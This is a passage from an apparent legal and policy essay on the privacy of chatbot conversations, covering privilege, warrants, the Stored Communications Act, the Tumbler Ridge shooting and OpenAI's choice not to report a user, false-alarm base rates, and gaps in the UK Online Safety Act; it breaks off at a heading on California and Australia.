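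Two other courts have protected litigants' use of AI. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a magistrate judge in Michigan held that the work-product doctrine covered a self-represented woman's ChatGPT exchanges, and a court in Colorado reached a similar result. These rulings fit with *Heppner* better than they first appear to. Someone without a lawyer has to develop her own strategy, so protecting only lawyers' thinking would leave hers unprotected. Work-product protection is also harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. A litigant generally gives it up only by showing the material to her opponent or making it likely that her opponent will get it, so a company's right to read the chats matters less.

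### Confidential from whom?

Rakoff concluded that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, a phrase very close to the one courts use for searches. But the two tests differ because privilege and the Fourth Amendment offer different protections. The Fourth Amendment usually only requires the police to get a warrant before searching. Privilege keeps evidence out even when they have a valid warrant, so courts define it narrowly.

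| | *Chatrie* | *Heppner* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the police conduct a search? | May the defendant keep the documents from prosecutors? |
| Source of the records | Google | The defendant's home |
| Importance of sharing with the company | Did not end the protection | One of several reasons for refusing it |
| Benefit to someone who wins the point | The police generally need a valid warrant | Prosecutors cannot use the communication even with a warrant |

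A communication can lack privilege and still be protected from a warrantless search. A letter to a friend is not privileged, and a court can make the friend testify about what it said, but the police still need a warrant to open it in the post. If *Chatrie* extends to chats, the story of the tortured neighbour is in the same position. It is not privileged, because the writer was not consulting a lawyer, but an officer who is merely curious about the writer could not demand the log.

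A court would therefore be wrong to use *Heppner* to decide a Fourth Amendment case. Rakoff partly invited this mistake by adding that AI users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a platform, which is the language of *Smith*. The Supreme Court declined to apply that reasoning to location records four months later.

### The Stored Communications Act

A statute may protect users even where the Constitution does not. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when it feared that data held by a computer company might have no constitutional protection. The Act restricts when certain companies may voluntarily disclose users' messages and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure.

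The Stored Communications Act applies to two types of provider. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages, as an email or telephone company does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as a cloud storage company does. The distinction made sense when these were separate businesses, but one company now often does both.

Communications privacy law fits chatbots awkwardly because no person is on the other end. Riana Pfefferkorn, a specialist in surveillance law, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that this makes no difference. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer answers. They have also treated search queries and text typed into online forms as the contents of communications. By the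 same reasoning, both the prompt and the reply are content. She draws on Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who found support in the Act's legislative history for the view that a prompt counts as content even without a second person. Salgado and Pell regard AI companies as at least remote computing services, and Pfefferkorn reads them as implying that the companies are communication services too. She concludes only that the companies are one or both.

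Their case that prompts are content is convincing, but the Act may not always require a warrant for them. Its text requires one for messages that a communication service has held in electronic storage for 180 days or less, but lets the government obtain older messages, and those held by a remote computing service, with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the user. *Warshak* held this unconstitutional for email, and large providers have since insisted on a warrant for all content. The Act's protection for remote computing also depends on the provider having no right to look at the content for purposes other than storage or processing. An operator that trains on chats or uses them to choose advertisements has claimed that right. A user who has opted out of training may therefore have a stronger claim under the Act than one who has not, even if their prompts are identical.

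In practice, the government has been getting warrants. OpenAI gives American police the content of chats only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". Pfefferkorn reports that xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas and court orders, but the FBI still used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok. Getting a warrant is a sign of caution more than a concession that the law requires one, because agents may just be reusing the forms they have for email.

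The Act lets a company disclose content without any demand in some cases, such as in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, or with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient. The consent exception again raises the question of whether the operator is an audience. If OpenAI is the intended recipient of a prompt, it could arguably consent to disclosure on its own, and the Act would protect users very little. Courts that accept Pfefferkorn's argument will have to treat the operator as the carrier of the prompt for this purpose, even though its computers also answer the prompt.

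None of this helps users whose chats are on their own devices. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which, according to police, the suspect gave officers his passcode and agreed to a search of his phone. The officers found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. They did not have to go to OpenAI for the chats, just as prosecutors did not have to go to Anthropic for Heppner's.

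### Searching for everyone who typed a prompt

The first publicly known warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user by his prompts dates from September 2025. Agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by his online username. He had told an undercover agent about some harmless exchanges with ChatGPT, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had shared the reply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant described the user by that question, its approximate date and ChatGPT's answers, and ordered OpenAI to hand over his name, login details, IP addresses and session histories for April 2025.

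This warrant was fairly narrow, because the suspect had said the prompt was his and it was so odd that probably nobody else had typed it that day. But if OpenAI could find one account from a prompt, it may be able to list every account that entered a given prompt. Police could then work backwards from a crime to a suspect, as they did in *Chatrie*.

Suppose police find that a man has been tortured in his home, suspect a neighbour, and ask a chatbot operator for the names of everyone who has requested a story about torturing a neighbour. If 4,000 people have, police could receive the names of at least 3,999 people who had nothing to do with the crime, and each of their requests would look incriminating next to the police report. Such a warrant would expose what innocent people had imagined, which a geofence warrant does not do because it covers only their locations.

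Whether a judge could approve a prompt warrant depends partly on what the police must show is probable. In *Chatrie* the government defended its warrant by saying that Google's database probably contained evidence that would help solve the robbery. On that view, the police need only show a good chance that the culprit is somewhere in the log. Critics of such warrants say the police should have a reason to suspect each person whose records they examine, and few of the 4,000 would meet that standard. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held a geofence warrant invalid as a modern general warrant, the kind of open-ended warrant the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. The Supreme Court did not settle the question.

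The critics have the better argument when many people type the same prompt. A large database will nearly always contain something useful, so the government's version would permit almost any search of it. The Sherlock Holmes warrant is easier to defend because the suspect's statement connected the prompt to him before anyone searched the log.

Once a company starts to comply, such warrants can multiply quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn notes that they came to make up over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Lopez reports that Google objected to 3,000 warrants that judges had signed, arguing that they were too broad, and that police did not pursue 2,500 of those. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants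 for that data.

OpenAI requires legal demands to identify the user's account unambiguously, which would exclude a request for everyone who typed a particular prompt. But a company can change its policy, and a judge can order it to comply anyway. Legislation would be more reliable. Utah already restricts warrants based on search terms, according to Lopez, and some groups want to ban reverse warrants.

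### Chat logs in other people's lawsuits

Private litigants do not need a warrant. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant material from the other, and the judge weighs the material's usefulness against the burden of producing it and any harm to privacy. The Fourth Amendment has little bearing on these demands because they don't come from the government.

Users' conversations have become part of the copyright litigation that The New York Times and other publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI, though the users are not parties to it and most have no connection with the newspaper. On 5 January 2026 the court issued an order on the users' privacy. Rakoff quoted the order in *Heppner* and read it to mean that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to ChatGPT and that OpenAI "retains in the normal course of its business".

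This reasoning undervalues the users' privacy interest. Users typed the conversations voluntarily, but that doesn't mean they agreed to give them to a newspaper's lawyers. On Nissenbaum's account of privacy, a new recipient and a new purpose both need justifying. A court may still be right to order disclosure if the logs are important to the case and it limits who sees them. But the justification would be that the need for the logs outweighs the users' privacy interest, not that this interest is minimal.

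The Stored Communications Act has no general exception for civil subpoenas, and courts have often refused to let litigants use them to get the contents of emails from a provider. If prompts are contents under the Act, as Pfefferkorn argues, an operator such as OpenAI could raise the same objection. A litigant could reply that the operator is the recipient of the prompts and that a court can order it to consent. The litigant would then be asking the court to treat OpenAI as a party to the conversation, whereas a user resisting the police would want it treated as a mere carrier.

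### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege", comparing a conversation with a chatbot to one with a doctor or a lawyer. The argument for it begins with the existing privileges, which are meant to let clients and patients speak openly. People now tell chatbots the kinds of things they tell doctors and lawyers, as did the ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey who had sought mental health support.

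Inequality between clients strengthens the argument. Curl and Kshirsagar, who do not propose a general AI privilege, point out that a wealthy client can hire an interpreter at $50–150 an hour or a forensic accountant at $300–500 and keep the privilege. A poorer client who uses a chatbot for the same work may lose it. The Supreme Court considered a similar inequality in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), when it recognised a privilege for psychotherapy and extended it to licensed social workers, partly because people of modest means often go to them instead of a psychiatrist.

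The law professor Ira Robbins made the main case against a privilege for AI conversations in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which Rakoff cited. He argued that privileges protect a trusting relationship between people. A social worker who betrays a patient can lose her licence, a penalty that a chatbot doesn't face. This is a good objection to privilege for chatbots as they now operate. It is less persuasive in principle, because a legislature could require operators to keep conversations confidential and punish them if they didn't.

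A harder problem is how much the privilege would cover. Lawyers and therapists talk to clients about a limited range of matters, and privilege does not cover help with a future crime even in those conversations. People use the same chatbot to plan dinner and draft contracts, and some use it to prepare a fraud. A privilege for everything they type would keep a large share of ordinary evidence from courts, including evidence that could clear an innocent defendant. It could also help the operator, because a parent suing the company over what its chatbot told a child would need the conversation as evidence. Someone harmed by a user might need it too. A legislature could reduce that risk by giving the privilege to the user alone, but someone harmed by a user would still need that user's permission to use the conversation.

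Operators that ask courts to treat conversations as being as confidential as a medical consultation weaken their case by training on those conversations, paying contractors to read them and scanning them for misuse. If they want the privilege, they could reasonably be required to give up some of those uses.

Narrower rules would avoid most of these problems. Courts could protect a client's use of AI to prepare for a conversation with a lawyer, whether or not the lawyer suggested it, and a legislature could extend therapist-style confidentiality to services that accept a therapist's duties. Neither change would protect the man who role-plays with Mia, since he is not asking for advice. He would have to rely on the police needing a warrant and on the operator keeping the conversation no longer than it must.

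## The company as witness: the Tumbler Ridge case

A warrant requirement protects users only when the police have to ask the company for their conversations. A company that has read a conversation can go to the police unasked, or it can tell nobody. OpenAI told nobody when it banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 who had described scenarios of gun violence. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

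### From the ban to the lawsuits

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Its automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not refer her to the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning". *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts.

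Van Rootselaar evaded the ban by opening a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

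On 29 April the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. The lawsuits allege that a specialised safety team judged the threat credible and specific and urged the company's leaders to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the leaders overruled it. They also allege that OpenAI did nothing when she continued the same conversations on the second account. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, OpenAI's experts thought the case serious enough to report, which would be hard to reconcile with the company's letter to Solomon.

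Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, had sued by early September, according to MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). The government of British Columbia is suing for negligence too.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases on two grounds. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that in September the company argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, because they raise questions about the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools. On 7 December it argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI counted more than 1,800 refusals of the shooter's prompts and more than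 500 recommendations that she seek professional help. These counts help OpenAI rebut the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they are less useful against the claim that it missed a warning, since a company could notice a user whose prompts its model had refused that many times.

### Why the judge unsealed the conversations

OpenAI asked the court to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026. American courts presume that the public may see what the parties file, so a party that wants secrecy must give specific and compelling reasons. Corley found that OpenAI had not done so. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already made many of the conversations public.

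OpenAI had given three reasons for keeping the conversations sealed. It cited the police investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for them to stay sealed. It referred vaguely to British Columbia's privacy law. But in more than a month, nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest, and the provincial government wanted the material public. OpenAI also cited the Stored Communications Act, but Corley held that it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

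Corley allowed narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making explosives and other weapons. The British Columbia lawyer Kyla Lee writes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026) that some names also stay hidden for safety reasons. The plaintiffs asked Corley to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused. She thought the public should be able to see how ChatGPT responded to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems, which is a central issue in the cases. She ordered the release for 8 December and gave the parties 14 days to discuss how to file the weapons material under seal.

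The ruling supports a narrower conclusion than Kyla Lee's, which is that people cannot claim the same privacy interest in what they type into a chatbot, because a company holds the record. Corley found only that OpenAI, which had the burden of proof, had not proved that the Act applied. She did not hold that chatbots fall outside the Act, so another operator could still win with Pfefferkorn's argument that it covers prompts and replies. OpenAI might have lost even if it had proved that the Act applied, because the Act restricts what providers disclose, not what judges do with documents already in the court's files.

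The ruling also shows that users may have nobody to represent their own interest in privacy. Van Rootselaar was dead, and only the company, which her conversations might embarrass, argued for secrecy. Living users may also go unheard if nobody tells them that their logs are involved in someone else's lawsuit. Judges could reduce this problem by notifying the user, or by appointing a lawyer to argue for privacy when the user cannot.

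A court can also order a company to give logs to the other side in a lawsuit without making them public. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's conversations to the lawyers of the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The presumption of public access that Corley applied concerns court filings, so it gives nobody a right to see the log of the writer who invented a tortured neighbour.

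### What an operator must report

American online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Since 2024, a large provider that repeatedly fails to report can face fines of up to $1 million. But Congress expressly declined to require providers to monitor users or search for such material, so a company that never looks will have little to report.

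The duty covers pictures and video, along with some crimes such as child sex trafficking. It does not cover written fiction, so neither the neighbour story nor an invented text about child abuse would trigger it. OpenAI goes further than the duty on pictures by reporting "child endangerment" to NCMEC as well as CSAM.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for January to June 2026. The company made 75,027 in the same months of 2025. One user or one picture can lead to several reports, so these figures are not counts of offenders. A rise can also reflect better detection or a change in the company's criteria, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

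Some reports are wrong. Software can compare digital fingerprints to recognise pictures of child sexual abuse that investigators have already catalogued, and this method rarely makes mistakes. For new pictures, companies need a classifier that predicts from the content whether a picture shows abuse. In 2022, The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's classifier flagged the photographs, the company closed his account, and the police obtained a warrant for everything in it. The police cleared him, but Google did not give the account back.

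Irish figures provide a rare check on a whole year's reports. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that police there received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. About a fifth contained child abuse material, and more than a tenth were false alarms. These referrals concerned pictures and videos, which an officer can judge by looking at them. A threat in a chat is harder to verify because the same words can be part of a plan or a story.

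### What an operator may report

American law mostly lets the company decide whether to report planned violence. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception allows, but does not require, an operator to give the authorities a user's messages when it believes in good faith that someone is in serious danger. The authorities can also ask for the messages before the company offers them. OpenAI received ten emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026.

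The exception covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American one. On a strict reading, OpenAI could have used it to send the text of the chats to the RCMP only through an American agency such as the FBI. The company might instead have relied on users' consent to its privacy policy. Canada's federal privacy statute also lets companies disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but they must then promptly notify the person the information is about in writing.

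The question Corley left open therefore affects reports to the police as well as lawsuits. If the Act applies to chatbots, an operator that reports users in less urgent cases risks breaking it, unless another exception, such as consent, covers the disclosure. If the Act does not apply, an American operator may voluntarily give the police almost any conversation, subject to its own promises and other privacy laws.

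The Fourth Amendment does little to stop a company from voluntarily giving a chat to the authorities, because it restrains only the government. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery firm opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents did not need a warrant to look again at what the employees had already seen. By the same reasoning, if an OpenAI reviewer reads three conversations and sends them to the FBI, agents may probably read those three without a warrant. They would need one to read the rest of the account, assuming that courts extend *Chatrie* from location records to chats.

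Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that only a company's software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system had matched four of a man's email attachments to known CSAM, but no employee had opened them. The federal appeals court for the western states held that police needed a warrant to open the attachments because they would learn more than Google had. Two other appeals courts had allowed police to view files in similar cases. Users have a stronger argument for requiring a warrant when a classifier has flagged their text. A match to a known image identifies the particular picture, but an officer given a score of 0.93 for "violent threat" still has to read the text to learn what the user wrote.

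A company that searches on the government's orders can count as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to its search. Congress requires companies to report CSAM but not to search for it, and courts have relied on that choice when treating companies' scanning as private. A law that required operators to scan every chat for violent plans would weaken the argument that the scanning is private, and defendants could ask judges to exclude the evidence the law was meant to produce.

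### Does a chatbot company have a duty to warn?

People in the United States generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception covers therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he was going to kill a woman. The psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists, because of their special relationship with their patients, must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens.

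OpenAI argues that it does not share this duty. It has no patients, and nobody at the company had examined Van Rootselaar or met her. The duty also depends on an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and killed one within a day of his release. The same court found that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not said which child. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI seem to have anticipated this problem, since they allege a threat against "real people".

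The families can reply that OpenAI was not an ordinary bystander, because it had chosen to monitor its users, employed specialists to assess threats and knew enough to ban her. However, a duty based on monitoring would reward companies that don't monitor. A court could avoid that by also requiring operators to take reasonable steps to look for threats, but that would be a much larger duty than the one in *Tarasoff*, where the therapist simply listened to his patient.

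The company's position also fits poorly with Altman's call for an "AI privilege". Therapists have both a privilege and a duty to warn, so an operator that asks for the privilege should expect legislators to raise the duty.

Other cases may test the duty on different facts. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has told a Florida court that it could not have known what the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning. The stalking case is closer to *Tarasoff* because the alleged victim is a particular woman. In that case, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's safety system had flagged the alleged stalker for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account.

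### The threshold before and after the shooting

When OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, it referred users to the police only if it found an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The law professor Michael Geist (2026) quotes this standard in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. Sixteen days after the shooting, the company told Solomon that under an "enhanced" protocol it would refer the same account to the police if the account were discovered now. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when it had made the changes. OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

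The published wording has changed less than this suggests. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, which appeared after Altman's apology, still quotes OpenAI's standard for notifying the police as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account to the police, either it reads "imminent" very loosely or it applies criteria that the sentence does not state. Anthropic's stated standard is broader and does not mention imminence. It allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

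Rijo reported that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Even if it made twice that many in half a year, it would have sent about 300 times as many reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. The legal duty to report explains part of the difference, as does the fact that an illegal picture is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent conversation usually isn't.

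Canadian politicians considered replacing the company's discretion with a rule. In the weeks after the shooting, Solomon raised the possibility of a law requiring operators to report to the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. He and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objected to relying on chatbot access restrictions, because these would not establish what companies should do with an alarming conversation from a user of any age.

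Solomon also said that OpenAI would recheck old flagged cases against its new standard and pass serious ones to the RCMP. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this. OpenAI can recheck only the conversations it has kept, so a policy of rechecking old cases gives operators a reason to store users' violent fiction for years in case the threshold changes again.

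Others doubted that more reporting was the answer. Geist argued for transparency about how companies decide. Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Canada's constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Kyla Lee sees a strong argument that this protection covers chatbot conversations, though she knows of no Canadian appeal court that has decided the point. A mandatory reporting law could be challenged on that ground.

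British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the June 2025 decision. In October the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A privacy regulator could check whether the reviewers applied their own standard and still keep people's conversations private, which would be difficult in a lawsuit.

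### False alarms among half a billion users

When a system looks for something rare, most of the people it flags will be harmless, even if it is very accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users, and that 500 of them are planning serious violence and mention it in their chats. If a classifier flags 90% of those 500 and 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 450 planners and about 500,000 other people.

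If *p* is the share of users who are planning violence, *s* the share of planners whom the classifier catches and *f* the share of other users whom it flags by mistake, then

false flags per true flag = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ *sp*.

With these numbers, the classifier would produce about 1,100 false flags for each true one, because planners are so rare. If planners were a hundred times as common, it would produce about 11.

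Human reviewers can remove most of the errors. Suppose strict reviewers refer 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged people to the police, while reviewers with a lower threshold refer 95% and 5%.

| | Planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 499,999,500 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 450 | About 500,000 |
| Referred by strict reviewers | 360 | About 5,000 |
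| Referred by lenient reviewers | About 428 | About 25,000 |

Under the strict rule, police would hear about 14 harmless people for every planner. Moving to the lenient rule would report 68 more planners to the police, along with 20,000 more harmless people, or nearly 300 for each extra planner. Politicians who ask a company to lower its threshold after an attack are asking for this change, and its ratio of harmless people to planners is much worse than the average suggests.

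The example probably assumes too few mistakes by reviewers. The harmless chats that reach them are the ones that look most like threats, including realistic fiction, so reviewers may wrongly refer more than 1%. They could make fewer mistakes by checking the user's other conversations for a real name, an address or signs of preparation. That would spare some writers a visit from the police, but a stranger would have to read much more of their writing.

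Base rates are a good reason for OpenAI not to have reported every user its software flagged, but a weaker reason for not reporting Van Rootselaar. By the time OpenAI decided not to refer her, people had read her posts and discussed them, so the chance that she was dangerous was far higher than for a typical flagged user. If the safety team did recommend telling the RCMP, the company can't justify overruling it by pointing to a classifier's errors.

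### Missed warnings, police visits and silence

A ratio of 14 to one does not by itself make reporting wrong. If each referral led to a short, courteous conversation, most people would accept 14 of them to prevent a school shooting. Whether reporting is justified depends on how often a referral would prevent violence, how the police treat people who turn out to be harmless, and how users behave once they know the company may report them.

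Warnings are common before mass shootings. Peterson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 people who committed mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019 and found that nearly half had told someone of their intentions beforehand. Many of the 67 averted school attacks in a 2021 US Secret Service study came to light after a classmate reported something. Unlike a reviewer in another country, who has only the text, a classmate knows the person and can tell a bad joke from a change in behaviour.

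Nobody can say whether a referral would have saved the people in Tumbler Ridge. The police would have received it eight months before the attack, and they might have found grounds to act or closed the file. OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia suggests that it will try to focus on what local institutions knew and did. That could reduce its share of the blame, but a referral can matter precisely when others hold the rest of the information.

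The best evidence on false alarms comes from American schools, many of which use software to scan what pupils type on school accounts. In Lawrence, Kansas, a program called Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, the Associated Press reported in 2025. In Tennessee, an alert led to the arrest of a 13-year-old girl who, in a chat with classmates, had made an offensive joke about killing people. According to her family's lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Adults who write violent fiction at home don't have school staff who can tell the police they are harmless.

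People also change what they write and read when they think somebody is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. He found that visits to terrorism-related articles fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison. Reading them was lawful, and nobody had threatened the readers. A chatbot user who knows that the company sends some conversations to the police has a more definite reason to keep quiet.

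People can also die when potentially violent patients stop confiding in others. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states with and without a mandatory duty for therapists to warn, and estimated that the duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may stop confiding in their therapists, or therapists may avoid patients who might be violent. A comparison between states cannot exclude every other cause, and Edwards could not observe what patients left unsaid. But his finding is evidence against assuming that more reporting means less violence. If ChatGPT did urge Van Rootselaar to seek help more than 500 times, it could do so only because she kept writing to it.

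If an operator already monitors its users, the evidence favours reporting in narrow circumstances over either silence or a general duty to report. Its reviewers should refer a user when they find signs of a real plan, such as an actual target or steps towards carrying it out, even if the date is months away, because requiring imminence makes little sense for a planned attack. Van Rootselaar's account may have met that standard, depending on what the families can prove. The neighbour story would not, however cruel its details, because the standard does not treat a violent imagination as a warning.

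The operator should also send the police only the conversations that support its concern, not everything the user has ever typed. A count of referrals shows only how often a company goes to the police, so outsiders who want to judge its threshold also need to know how many of the people it named turned out to be planning anything.

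## Laws that regulate the chatbot service instead of the user

A legislature worried about one-to-one chats can regulate them as a service, as it regulates gambling in a casino. It would place duties on the company that supplies the chatbot instead of punishing users or making companies report them. The man who role-plays abusing Mia would then face no penalty, but the law could limit what the chatbot writes for him, make it show warnings, or require him to prove his age first. Mill hesitated over a rule of this kind when he discussed gambling-house keepers. Britain, California and Australia have begun to apply such rules to chatbots.

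### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Parliament wrote the *Online Safety Act 2023* mainly for services that connect people. Most of its duties fall on search engines and on "user-to-user" services, where one person may come across something another has made, uploaded or shared. A service counts as user-to-user if it has a sharing function, even if nobody uses that function. Companies that run either kind of service must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and also protect children from some lawful content.

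Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot that does not meet all three conditions is still only partly regulated. Ofcom (2026) pointed out in February that the main duties cover what users share with each other and what they find through a search, but not a one-to-one exchange that involves neither.

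The main duties therefore do not cover the story of the tortured neighbour while its writer keeps it in the chat, but they do if he shares it with other users of the service. Here the Act follows the ordinary distinction between private conduct and publication. That distinction is harder to follow with characters such as Mia. According to DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2024), Ofcom wrote to companies in November 2024 after people had used chatbots to create "virtual clones" of individuals. In the letter, Ofcom treated the output of a chatbot that one user creates and offers to others as user-generated content. If the man invented Mia himself, the main duties do not cover her replies. If he picked her from a library of characters that other users had made, they do, although his conversation is just as private.

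A separate part of the Act covers pornographic pictures, video and audio. It treats a picture as "published or displayed" even if software generated it in response to a prompt and it is "only visible or audible to that user". The company is the publisher, so the user commits no offence by asking for the picture. Since January 2025 the company has had to use highly effective age checks to keep such material from children. Text-only content is exempt. This part of the Act therefore allows a company to generate a written sexual scene with Mia for anyone, but requires it to check the user's age before generating a picture of one.

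The gap mattered when people used Grok to undress women in photographs. Ofcom could investigate how the pictures spread on X, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images. For that service, it could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks. Ofcom is using the same rules to investigate a companion chatbot from Novi, which had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*.

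### What Parliament changed in 2026

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Regulation has an advantage because no developer can guarantee what a language model will write. A regulator can ask whether a company took sensible precautions, but a criminal offence based on output could punish a company that did.

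The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gave ministers the power they wanted to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. It took effect on 29 April but places no duty on any chatbot company by itself. Ministers can use the power to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. The regulations could require companies to assess risks and report child sexual abuse content, and could let Ofcom investigate and fine them.

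The UK government has not yet closed the gap in its laws for AI chatbots. It opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 that runs until 26 January, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators. Reuters's *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how to close the gap rather than whether to. Until they act, the providers of two chatbots that pose the same risk can still have different duties.

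The power covers only illegal content and crime, so it would not let ministers stop a chatbot from producing lawful descriptions of the abuse of a fictional adult. The government treats the privacy of chatbot conversations as a reason to intervene, whereas the Wolfenden committee made the more usual argument that privacy was a reason for the law to stay out. DCMS warns that chatbots talk to one person, in private, often for hours, which makes harm harder for parents to see and for regulators to find. This argument is convincing for children, whom parents are entitled to supervise, but adults have no obligation to show anyone their conversations.

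Ministers will also have to decide how far Ofcom can make companies scan those conversations. Under the present Act, Ofcom can order a regulated service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse content in both public and private communications, but terrorist content only in public ones. The 2026 power allows ministers to create similar orders for AI services. If they did, they would need to say whether a conversation with a machine is a private communication, a question they can avoid under the definition of a user-to-user service.

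### California and Australia

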